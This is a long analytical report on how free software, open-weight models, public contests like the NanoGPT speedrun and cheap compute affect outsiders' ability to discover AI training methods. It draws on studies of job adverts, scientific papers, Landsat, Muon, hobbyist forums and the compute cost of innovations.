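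Rock concedes that other AI news from the same quarter could have contributed. There is firmer evidence that many people began learning AI at about that time. The number of people adding deep learning (the use of large neural networks) to their LinkedIn profiles grew quickly from late 2015. GitHub activity around AI software and Google searches for the subject also rose.

Employers also wanted the new skill. For *Stellar Skills* (2025), Menaguale, an economist at Princeton University, searched the text of American job adverts for mentions of TensorFlow. Demand grew steeply after the release, and most of it came from companies other than Google. Within a few years the adverts covered every broad industry in the official classification.

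Menaguale mainly asks why a company would give such software away. Google rents out computing power, and TensorFlow ran especially well on Google's own chips, so every programmer who learned it was a potential customer. After the release, the number of job adverts for people with experience of Google's cloud service began to grow faster, but the number for Amazon's and Microsoft's services did not.

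Menaguale estimates that the extra pay for Google cloud skills then fell by 84%, from about $24,000 a year to about $3,900, in a sample of 366,547 adverts that stated a salary. The true fall in November 2015 was probably smaller, because the 84% leaves out the trends in the statistical model, which show that the extra pay was already shrinking before the release. The figure is also for cloud skills, which are related to TensorFlow but not the same.

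If employers want more of a skill but pay a smaller premium for it, the likely reason is that many more people have learned it. Together the two studies are decent evidence that free software spreads AI skills through the economy. They provide little evidence on whether it speeds up the discovery of new methods, because a retailer that hires someone to predict sales with TensorFlow adds to the job figures, and perhaps to its own share price, without producing a new method. Neither study covers how the software changed researchers' own experiments, which interviews can describe better.

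A larger pool of trained people could still help frontier companies recruit, but that depends heavily on which skills became common. In Rock's model of the decision to learn, a worker's cost of learning is inversely proportional to ability. If a free tool halves that cost for everyone and the pay premium stays the same, learning becomes worthwhile for people with half the ability previously needed. The most able already had reason to learn, so on this account TensorFlow mainly added people below the old threshold, and a falling premium would have discouraged some of them. Rock also cites reports of top AI scientists earning more than $1 million a year in 2018, well after TensorFlow's release, which suggests that top research talent was still scarce.

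The model leaves out people who had the ability but not the opportunity, and data on average wages can't show how many there were.

### Open weights in scientific papers

Research papers are a more direct measure than job adverts. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research rather than only mentioning them. Dunivin excluded models used only to help write the paper, where software could identify them.

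Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT, from papers that use several. Papers that use one family tend to apply a model to a problem outside AI, while papers that use several are more often research on AI itself, where comparing models is part of the work. Dunivin acknowledges that this is only a rough guide.

In the first half of 2026, about 72% of the papers used an open-weight model. The share was 44% among papers that used one model family and 87% among those that used several. Open-weight models have become standard, particularly for research on AI. They let researchers keep an exact copy of a model, adapt it and examine its internals, which some safety research also requires.

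Much of the recent growth comes from Chinese models. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of papers that used a single model family, and DeepSeek appeared in 3%. Meta's Llama, the Western model that started the boom in open weights, fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, even as the use of open-weight models as a whole grew.

Dunivin also looked at the institutions of each paper's first and last authors. Of 48,129 single-family papers with enough information, 29% had at least one of these authors at an institution in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that such papers had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15% and 18.5%, respectively, so authors in China were not favoring open-weight models in general. Dunivin concludes that researchers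 pick a model for its price, performance, language and availability, and that the model they pick often happens to be open.

The author's country is known for just 40% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen, and the papers with no known country may differ from the rest.

These figures measure use, which can grow without any increase in research. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, so some authors who chose Qwen or Llama would presumably have used GPT otherwise. Switching may have saved them money or let them run an experiment that a closed model doesn't allow, but they might have written their papers anyway. Habibi similarly distinguishes a release that merely replaces an older model, which improves the available technology once, from one that leads to more research and so to further improvements.

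### Cheaper tools in other sciences

In other fields, economists have been able to count the research itself. One of the most detailed studies concerns Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. The American government transferred the programme to a private company in 1985. Images then cost $4,400 each, and buyers were not allowed to share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images for free.

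Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculated that a typical project needed at least six Landsat images. Its bill would have fallen from $26,400 to $15,000, or to much less if a colleague already had the images. They gathered about 24,000 publications that used or discussed Landsat and identified the part of the world each one was about.

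Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper access should matter more for blocks with many images, so they compared the two groups before and after 1995. The number of papers about well-covered blocks tripled relative to the number about poorly covered ones. The result changed little when they left out China, where science was expanding quickly, or when they compared Landsat papers with other work in the earth and environmental sciences.

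Quality also rose, at least as measured by citations. The number of highly cited papers went up by a factor of six, twice as much as the number of papers overall. The exact multiple is uncertain because the baseline was only about one highly cited paper a year for every 500 blocks. Still, the increase is evidence against the worry that newcomers only add weak work.

Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately from the change. Those who began using Landsat after 1995 tended to write about neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics, such as how freshwater snails spread disease in Sichuan, China. An American laboratory with a large budget could have bought those images at any time, but it had less reason to think of the question.

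In a second case, from biology, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements in the late 1990s with the chemical company DuPont over certain genetically engineered mice. One agreement covered Cre-lox, a technique for altering chosen genes. According to Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, this agreement let NIH scientists and those with NIH funding use the technique, and a separate deal allowed a non-profit laboratory in Maine to breed and distribute the mice.

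Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared research that built on these mice with research that built on other engineered mice. Easier access brought in new researchers and more varied lines of work. An earlier version of the paper reports a significant rise in the amount of follow-on research, which Murray and colleagues attribute to this greater variety.

They also tested a standard objection to openness, that people will stop making new tools if they can't control what others do with them. Researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice. This is reassuring, but academics can build a reputation by making a mouse at modest cost. A company that spends heavily to train a language model may respond differently to losing control of it.

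A cheaper tool can change who works together. Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games, became a cheap research instrument after hackers got it working with other equipment. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* reports that teams then needed motion-sensing specialists less. Specialists from other fields joined in, usually with generalists who knew something about several areas, and the resulting research combined a wider range of ideas. A domain expert who learns a little machine learning might also need a generalist partner to turn an unusual idea into a working model.

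### Whether the same would hold for AI

Evidence from other sciences suggests that wider access leads to more research, more varied research and, in the Landsat case, better research. For AI, only the increase in the amount of research has much direct support, and that support consists of GitHub activity. The adverts for TensorFlow skills show that the software reached many industries, but not that research ideas became more varied.

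Wider access may have a smaller effect on frontier AI than on satellite research. The Earth has thousands of regions that few people have studied, and a good paper about one of them is useful even if a better paper exists about another. Newcomers to satellite research can therefore easily avoid repeating each other's work. Capability researchers are more often trying to improve the same few things, and a method worse than the best available may add nothing to the frontier. Variety in their research then helps mainly by making it more likely that somebody finds a better method.

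Newcomers to Landsat also worked with the same images as everyone else, whereas people who depend on open weights often have to use models that are behind the best. Habibi compared the MMLU scores of 86 language models with their developers' decisions to release or withhold the weights. A 10-point larger lead over the best existing open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. Outsiders therefore tend to get models that the leading companies have already matched or passed.

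Outsiders with a free model still have to pay for compute, which rules out tests at frontier scale. Landsat may be a better comparison for research that needs little compute, such as finding new ways to prompt a model or adapting it to a specialist subject. An outsider with a free model has nearly everything that work requires, and the Landsat results give some reason to expect good ideas from unexpected people.

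## What outsiders discover in open contests and hobbyist communities

Public contests are better evidence of discovery than downloads, code changes or job adverts, which show only that people are busy. Each contest entry comes with working code, a date and a measured result. The best-documented contest in AI is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which anyone can try to train a small language model in record time. Developers later used one method from it, an optimizer called Muon, to train some of the leading open-weight models.

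### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan set up the contest, *Modded-NanoGPT*, in 2024. Contestants train a model on eight H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, reaches 3.28 on text it has not seen before (Jordan, 2024). At that loss, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely pieces. It has roughly 124 million weights, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Jordan took the target from Karpathy's reproduction of that version, which needed 45 minutes to reach it.

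The contest's reward is mostly publicity. Contestants may change the model's design, the training method or the code that runs on the chips, but not the text used for training and testing. Results vary a little from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. After the 21st record, Jordan also banned some software settings that saved a few seconds of training but could add half an hour of preparation.

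| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings and a newer way to encode word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a new feature of PyTorch |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several small changes at once |
| Late 2025 | About 2.2 minutes | Many changes, including refinements to Muon |
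| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many changes |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an AI system |

The latest time comes from *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) by Recursive, a company whose AI system proposes changes, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. The previous best was 79.7 seconds. Altogether, training has become about 35 times faster on the same number and type of chips.

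Taking part is fairly cheap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them (METR, July 2026). Each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They said contestants commonly test ideas on a single H100 or on Google's Colab service, and use all eight chips only for the final runs.

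The two contestants estimated that six records took them an average of 24 hours each, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the rules, and ten minutes on the most recent. METR combined the interviews with a language model's guesses about the other records and estimated that all the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time researcher. This estimate excludes the research behind the papers that contestants borrowed from and the time spent by people who never set a record.

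The remark about ideas and compute probably doesn't apply to frontier companies. A contestant can test any change at full size in a couple of minutes, because the goal is a small model. A frontier company wants to improve a giant model, and testing a change at full size could cost millions of dollars.

### Borrowed and invented ideas

In an earlier study, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 people had set by March 2026, with help from an AI model. By then, training had become 31 times faster. Methods that contestants imported unchanged made it 6.7 times faster, methods they adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and methods they invented made it another 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply, so if every halving of the time counts equally, inventions account for about a seventh of the progress.

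Much of the rest of the gains came from adopting improvements made elsewhere. In November 2024, for example, one contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers had just released. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) spreads the contest's gains over the seven years since GPT-2 instead of the two years of the contest. On that basis, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year, close to what Gundlach and co-workers had found for small models by other means. So contestants seem to have spent much of their first year collecting improvements that the field already had.

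Invented methods became more common as participants ran out of easy ones to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented method, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates that a 1% speedup took about eight times as much effort when the idea was new as when it was borrowed.

Since January 2025, though, the work needed for each 1% of progress has been surprisingly stable, at roughly 16 hours, while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the research production function, this corresponds to a β of about zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak, because a language model estimated most of the figures, and it estimated seven hours for one record that took its author 40.

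### A contestant with no job in AI

The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20% over the next three months, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Most of the new improvements came from one person who had a job outside AI and had been tinkering with language models in their free time for about six months.

One of these improvements shows how such a person can make a discovery. Language models contain many attention heads, components that let each piece of text draw on earlier pieces. Several heads in a model often draw only on the piece just before, which uses a lot of computation for a simple operation. The contestant added a small shortcut that mixes a little of the previous piece directly into the current one. During training, the model learned to add about 7% on average.

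The contestant's main advice was to try many ideas instead of waiting for a good one. The contestant had at first worked hard to predict whether each idea would work, but found it better to test any plausible idea immediately, because most of the learning came from explaining the result. The contestant also recommended starting from the model's own behaviour, because people who apply one published paper after another tend to have the same ideas as other readers of those papers.

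Feedback mattered just as much. The contestant had no teachers, colleagues or friends in AI, and otherwise learned only by reading. In the speedrun, timed runs quickly and reliably showed whether each idea worked, and other contestants discussed the results. This made up for part of what a researcher gets from working in a laboratory. Contests may therefore help entrants by providing feedback that free courses and software don't provide by themselves.

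The same contestant assumed that frontier companies were well ahead of anything in the speedrun. This came up when some readers of an AI safety forum objected to publishing these methods. Nobody outside the companies can check the assumption. If it is right, many of the contest's inventions were new only to the public.

### How Muon works

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, is an optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights after each batch of text. A simple optimizer starts from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It averages recent gradients so that one unusual batch doesn't have too much influence, then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the error.

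Most of a language model's weights form large grids of numbers, called matrices. Any change to a matrix is a mixture of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength. If a few patterns are much stronger than the others, a simple optimizer mostly follows those few and barely acts on the rest. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong. For each matrix, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for the latest batch and blend it into a running average, M.
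2. Treat M as the product U × S × Vᵀ, in which S contains the strengths of the patterns, and U and V contain the patterns themselves.
3. Replace every strength in S with 1, which leaves U × Vᵀ.
4. Subtract a small multiple of the result from the weights.

Working out U, S and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead uses a shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration. The program shrinks M until no strength is above 1, and then applies this formula five times:

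x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Here x is the strength of any one pattern. The program applies the formula to the whole matrix by multiplying matrices, which AI chips do very quickly, so it never has to find the individual strengths. If two patterns start with strengths of 1 and 0.1, after five rounds their strengths are about 0.70 and 0.71. These aren't exactly 1, but Jordan found that anything from about 0.68 to 1.13 works well enough.

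In the speedrun, the Muon optimizer reached the same loss with about a third less text, and its extra computation added less than 2% to the running time. It also used less memory than Adam, the usual optimizer. The record time fell by about a fifth when Jordan introduced Muon.

### From the contest to Kimi K2

Jordan had arrived at many of Muon's details by trial and error in an earlier speedrun for classifying small images. The Newton–Schulz shortcut came from theory. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had proposed it in a paper about an older optimizer, Shampoo, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft. Jordan and Bernstein share credit for the October 2024 record.

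Money was not much of an obstacle. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy suggested for nanochat, a complete 25-minute run with the new optimizer would have cost about $10, although finding the optimizer took many more runs. Skill was more of an obstacle. Bernstein and Newhouse were writing original theory about optimizers, and Jordan already had a lot of experience with speedruns. Muon is good evidence that people can discover a valuable method without a frontier company's computers. It is weaker evidence that lower barriers bring in new researchers who make discoveries, because these three might well have been doing research anyway. They did rely on free software and data, though, including Karpathy's code.

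Jordan did not write a conventional paper about Muon. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that Jordan considers good-looking results in a paper weak evidence that an optimizer works, and quotes him as saying, "I only trust speedruns." A contest record comes with code that anyone can run, and rivals have already tried hard to beat it. That may help explain why companies noticed Muon so quickly.

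Within about a year, the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had used Muon to train their models. Kimi's developers found that a model trained with the contest version learned faster at first, but some of its weights then grew too large. They fixed this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the small speedrun model, so contestants had little reason to discover that a large model needs it.

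Large models also made Muon harder to run. Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but developers spread large models over hundreds or thousands of chips and may split a single matrix among several. NVIDIA has since added software to its training tools to handle these split matrices. In NVIDIA's tests on 256 chips, Kimi K2 trained with Muon at about 98% of its speed with the standard optimizer. NVIDIA also lists GLM-5, a later model, among those trained with Muon.

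A method that cost little to find was therefore used in very large models, but only after companies did work that its inventors could not have afforded. It's harder to say how much this sped up progress at the frontier. Kimi K2 and the GLM models are among the best open-weight models, but the makers of the strongest closed models publish little about their training, so it's hard to tell whether they use the method. Others might have found something similar before long, since Shampoo and the new theory were already public.

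### Whether the other improvements work at scale

Muon is the exception among the contest's inventions. METR also rates some of the later ones as deep, including a new kind of attention, but gives no example of a giant model that uses them. Most of the evidence on the contest's methods as a group comes from small models.

In October 2024, Jordan applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times the usual size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the same methods were then about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's, so most of the benefit seems to carry over to the larger model, although the two comparisons use different tests. Gundlach also finds similar gains at both sizes, though they are slightly larger for the small model.

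A model with 1.5 billion weights is tiny by frontier standards. Jordan concedes that some of the methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model. Other gains may come from settings that happen to suit a model of exactly this size. Gundlach adds that none of the contest's methods clearly belongs to the small group of innovations whose benefits grow greatly with scale, such as the transformer design behind today's language models. METR, however, treats Muon as one of these innovations.

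The methods have helped people who train small models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying in January 2026 that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun, so the contest contributed to the steep fall in the cost of beating GPT-2.

### What AI agents add to the contest

Coding agents now compete as well, and their results help separate two skills a contestant needs: finding the best combination of known methods and thinking of a new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company let two agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimizer and related settings.

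The agents did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, a newer version of the H100. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. Even at nanochat's price for H100s, the computing would have cost more than $40,000, over ten times what either of METR's interviewees had spent in total.

The agents depended heavily on people's work. They could read the public entries, and the winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. When the human record overtook theirs during the experiment, they needed the new human methods to get ahead again. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none beat the baseline.

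Some of this was due to poor research practice rather than a lack of imagination. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without adjusting basic settings to suit it, so they may have rejected good ideas. They kept adding components and seldom checked whether the old ones still helped. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

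Prime Intellect wondered whether reading other people's entries had made the agents less original, so for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) it cut them off from the internet, gave them a basic version of the code that needed 3,290 steps, and told them that a better method existed. It made 153 attempts with 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps to 2,726. The best human result claimed by then was 2,600, so the model closed 82% of the gap between the basic version and that result.

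The successful methods all resembled published ones, which were probably in the models' training data. Most of the models produced similar ideas, and the best models did better because they experimented more carefully. They repeated tests that had borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

These experiments suggest that the agents of mid-2026 were good at recombining human ideas and poor at originating them, though stronger models have come out since. The experiments don't show that people are much better at inventing on demand, because Prime Intellect did not give human contestants the same task. Most human records are not very original either. Imported and adapted methods account for a 20-fold speedup out of the contest's 31-fold total, and METR found that the first four records credited partly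 to AI agents looked much like an average recent human one.

Agents can therefore already do much of what a typical contestant does. If they become cheap enough, bringing more people with ordinary skills into contests like this one will help less. A person with a new idea may contribute more than before, because agents can quickly test the idea and combine it with others.

### What most hobbyists do

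Very few hobbyists enter speedruns, but many more run and modify open-weight models at home. Many of them meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made there from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic and then closely read about 130 of the most discussed ones.

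Members mostly want a model they can rely on and control. A company can change or withdraw an online model at any time, while a downloaded one stays the same and lets users keep private data on their own computers. Some members want to avoid a company's restrictions on what its model will discuss, and others simply enjoy experimenting. Difficult software and the better performance of closed models put people off.

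Community members build and share datasets, tests for comparing models, and programs that run models on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues describe this as user innovation, in which people solve their own problems and give away the solutions. Software that runs a model faster counts as capability research in a broad sense. But much of the effort goes into making each new model work with the community's existing tools, and Lee and colleagues urge model developers to do this themselves so that volunteers have more time for new projects.

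The study used discussions selected to suit its questions, so it can't show what share of members do original work. Participation was uneven, and half of the 5,647 people in the sample wrote just one comment. The hobbyists in this sample seem mainly to help existing models reach more people and more uses. That speeds up deployment and could occasionally lead to discoveries, even if most members never look for one.

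### How often outsiders succeed

Muon is famous because it worked, but we can't tell from one success how many attempts it took. METR points out that the contest's history has survivorship bias, since it includes only the ideas that set a record. Someone who spent 100 hours on the speedrun and found nothing would not appear in it.

Even among successful contestants, a few people account for most of the progress. Ten of the 38 record-setters that METR counted produced 90% of the speedup. METR takes this as some reassurance that it hasn't missed a large pool of other contributors. But the figure covers only people who set a record, so it doesn't rule out that many others tried and failed.

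GitHub gives a very rough idea of that number. By February 2025, users had made 241 copies of the contest's code, and Jordan listed nine contributors to the records. Many of the people who made copies probably never tried to set a record, and others may have tried without making a public copy. If the figures are roughly right, about one in 27 people who copied the code contributed to a record. Of the 77 records up to March 2026, Muon is the only one for which METR names large models that use the method.

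Contests also produce impressive numbers more easily than they produce methods like Muon. Researchers recently used the same contest format for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that training time fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold speedup. That is more than twice the NanoGPT speedup, but the size of a speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was as well as how good the new ideas are. To estimate how often wider access leads to a useful discovery, researchers would have to follow everyone who takes up a course, tool or contest, including those who give up.

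## Where the methods in leading models came from and what they cost to find

Besides holding contests, researchers can study what outsiders are able to discover by tracing each method in a leading model back to the people who found it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open-weight models when they came out in 2024. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow progress by limiting compute. The same data give an idea of how much people with few chips could have discovered.

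### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett read the developers' reports on both models and their predecessors, and catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that they had used or cited as an inspiration. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments, including test runs in which researchers remove part of a design to see how much that part helps. Barnett also worked out how many operations per second all the chips together could perform.

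The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in today's language models, were cheap. Its inventors at Google trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight P100 chips, and the experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations. At nanochat's price of about $3 an hour for an H100, the same computation would now cost $33 if the chips ran at full speed, and perhaps $100 in practice.

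FlashAttention took about 15 times as much computation to develop. It gives the same results as ordinary attention but uses the chip's memory more efficiently. The table lists these and other examples, with hardware speed converted to H100 equivalents.

| Innovation | What it does | Origin | Operations | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits rare words into common fragments | University, UK | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
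| Transformer, 2017 | Sets the model's overall design | Company, US | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| AdamW, 2017 | Adjusts the weights during training | University, Germany | 2 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps numbers inside the model in a steady range | University, UK | 1 × 10^20 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Splits the memory needed for training over many chips | Company, US | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Makes attention faster | University, US | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
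| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance a model's size against the amount of text | Company, UK and US | 1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Context parallelism, 2023 | Spreads a very long text over many chips | University, US | 1 × 10^21 | 400 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to guess several pieces ahead | Company, US and France | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation to find. Most of these reorganise the arithmetic without changing its result, often to spread it over more chips. Researchers can therefore test them by timing a few training steps instead of training a whole model, though they may need many chips to do so.

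About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. That much compute would cost a few thousand dollars at nanochat's price, which is about what each of METR's speedrun interviewees had spent in total. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s. The two halves differ slightly, and by the figures in Barnett's appendix only about a dozen innovations fit within both limits.

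The result for eight H100s is the weaker of the two, because the appendix gives hardware speeds for only 23 innovations. Twelve of the other 13 took more operations than training GPT-2 did, so their inventors probably had many chips. If all twelve needed more than eight H100s, the share would be closer to 40%. But a researcher could have used fewer chips for longer.

### Who found them

Barnett attributes 29 of the innovations to industry and seven to academia. Five of the academic ones needed little hardware: AdamW, byte-pair encoding, RMSNorm, FlashAttention and warp specialization, a way of dividing up work on a graphics chip that dates from 2014, three years before the Transformer. The other two needed much more computing power. Context parallelism used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s, and a study of training on high-quality data took more than 10^23 operations.

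Some of the industry innovations came from very small teams. SwiGLU, a change to the calculations inside each layer of a model, comes from a paper Noam Shazeer wrote alone, and took less computation than FlashAttention. Rotary position embedding, a way of representing the position of each piece of text, came from a Chinese company and used about one H100's worth of hardware. These discoveries needed only a small budget, but their inventors had jobs in the field.

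None of the 36 innovations is credited to a hobbyist. Muon isn't on the list because neither model used it. The catalogue may also undercount outsiders, since companies tend to cite their own work. Of the 17 innovations Barnett found for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself. The division into academia and industry doesn't identify entrants either, because a student who learned from free courses would count as an academic and a self-taught engineer at Meta would count as industry.

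### Why recent discoveries cost more

Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations used to find a typical one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the computing cost of a typical discovery roughly doubled each year.

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 operations each, which would cost at least $50,000 at nanochat's price, even if the chips ran at full speed. The eighth, a way of sharing work evenly between parts of a DeepSeek model, would cost about $2,300. Barnett calculates that if the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

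The trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, and in Barnett's data the number of operations rises with hardware speed. Researchers with less compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of improvement.

The published figures leave out failed experiments, which could cost far more than the successful ones. If each discovery took, for example, 20 times the compute reported in its paper, the Transformer would still have cost only about $660 at today's full-speed price, but most of the 2024 innovations would have cost more than $1 million each. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find the true ratio.

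Barnett could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind either. These companies have the largest computers, so their discoveries may well have needed more compute than those in the catalogue. The catalogue also mostly omits later work to check that a method still helps a large model, and innovations in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It is therefore good evidence that people have found important methods with little compute, but it can't show how many of today's frontier methods an outsider could find.

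### Gains that grow with scale

The cost of finding a method is a poor guide to how much it helps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this improvement by training small models and changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times implied by the separate results.

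Much of the missing progress seems to come from methods that help large models more than small ones. The main example is the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier piece. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each:

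loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α (unrelated to the α in the research production function) measures how quickly more compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the removable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM.

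The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with the quality of model the researcher wants. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a ratio of about 77 at compute levels typical of 2017. At 2023 levels, the ratio is 352, even for an early Transformer scaled up by the rules of the time.

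Together, these methods account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at the amount of computation used in 2023. Measured logarithmically, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws contribute 88% of that gain. At 10^16 operations, the gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The large figures are uncertain because even the biggest experiments were tiny. If the measured difference between the two exponents were off by 25%, the total gain could be from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the small-scale results held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

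People with few chips benefit less from such methods and may also fail to recognise them. The Transformer was an exception, because its advantage was obvious even in small tests. The advantage of the Chinchilla laws, which recommend more training text for a model of a given size, is harder to see. At around 10^20 operations, roughly the scale of a nanochat run, they give nearly the same result as the older rules, but at the scale of 2023 they save a factor of 3.7. The older rules were wrong partly because the researchers who devised them relied on small models.

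In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this saves a factor of two at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put the saving at a factor of 7 or 20 and found that it grows with compute. Small tests can also overstate a method's benefit. Another study it cites found that filtering the training text helps small models but eventually harms large ones.

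This is a particular concern because better data looks so valuable at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han, combined public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, which cost under $10 at nanochat's full-speed price, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Outsiders could clean data with few chips, but Patel and Han think that large models may benefit less from it, because they can absorb a lot of poor text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small tests barely measure.

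Small experiments can still detect gains that grow with scale if researchers test several sizes and compare the slopes. A speedrun at a single size can't show whether a gain grows. Gundlach and colleagues did their final runs in three days on eight V100s, chips much older than the H100. Falling compute prices also help, since an advantage that was hard to see may become obvious a decade later, when researchers can use more compute. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

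### The divide between universities and industry

University researchers already know how to build models, so their output is a good test of what skill can achieve without chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* classes a model as large if its compute is in the top quarter for its time. Universities made about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams made around 81%. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did.

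The gap has since widened for finished models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

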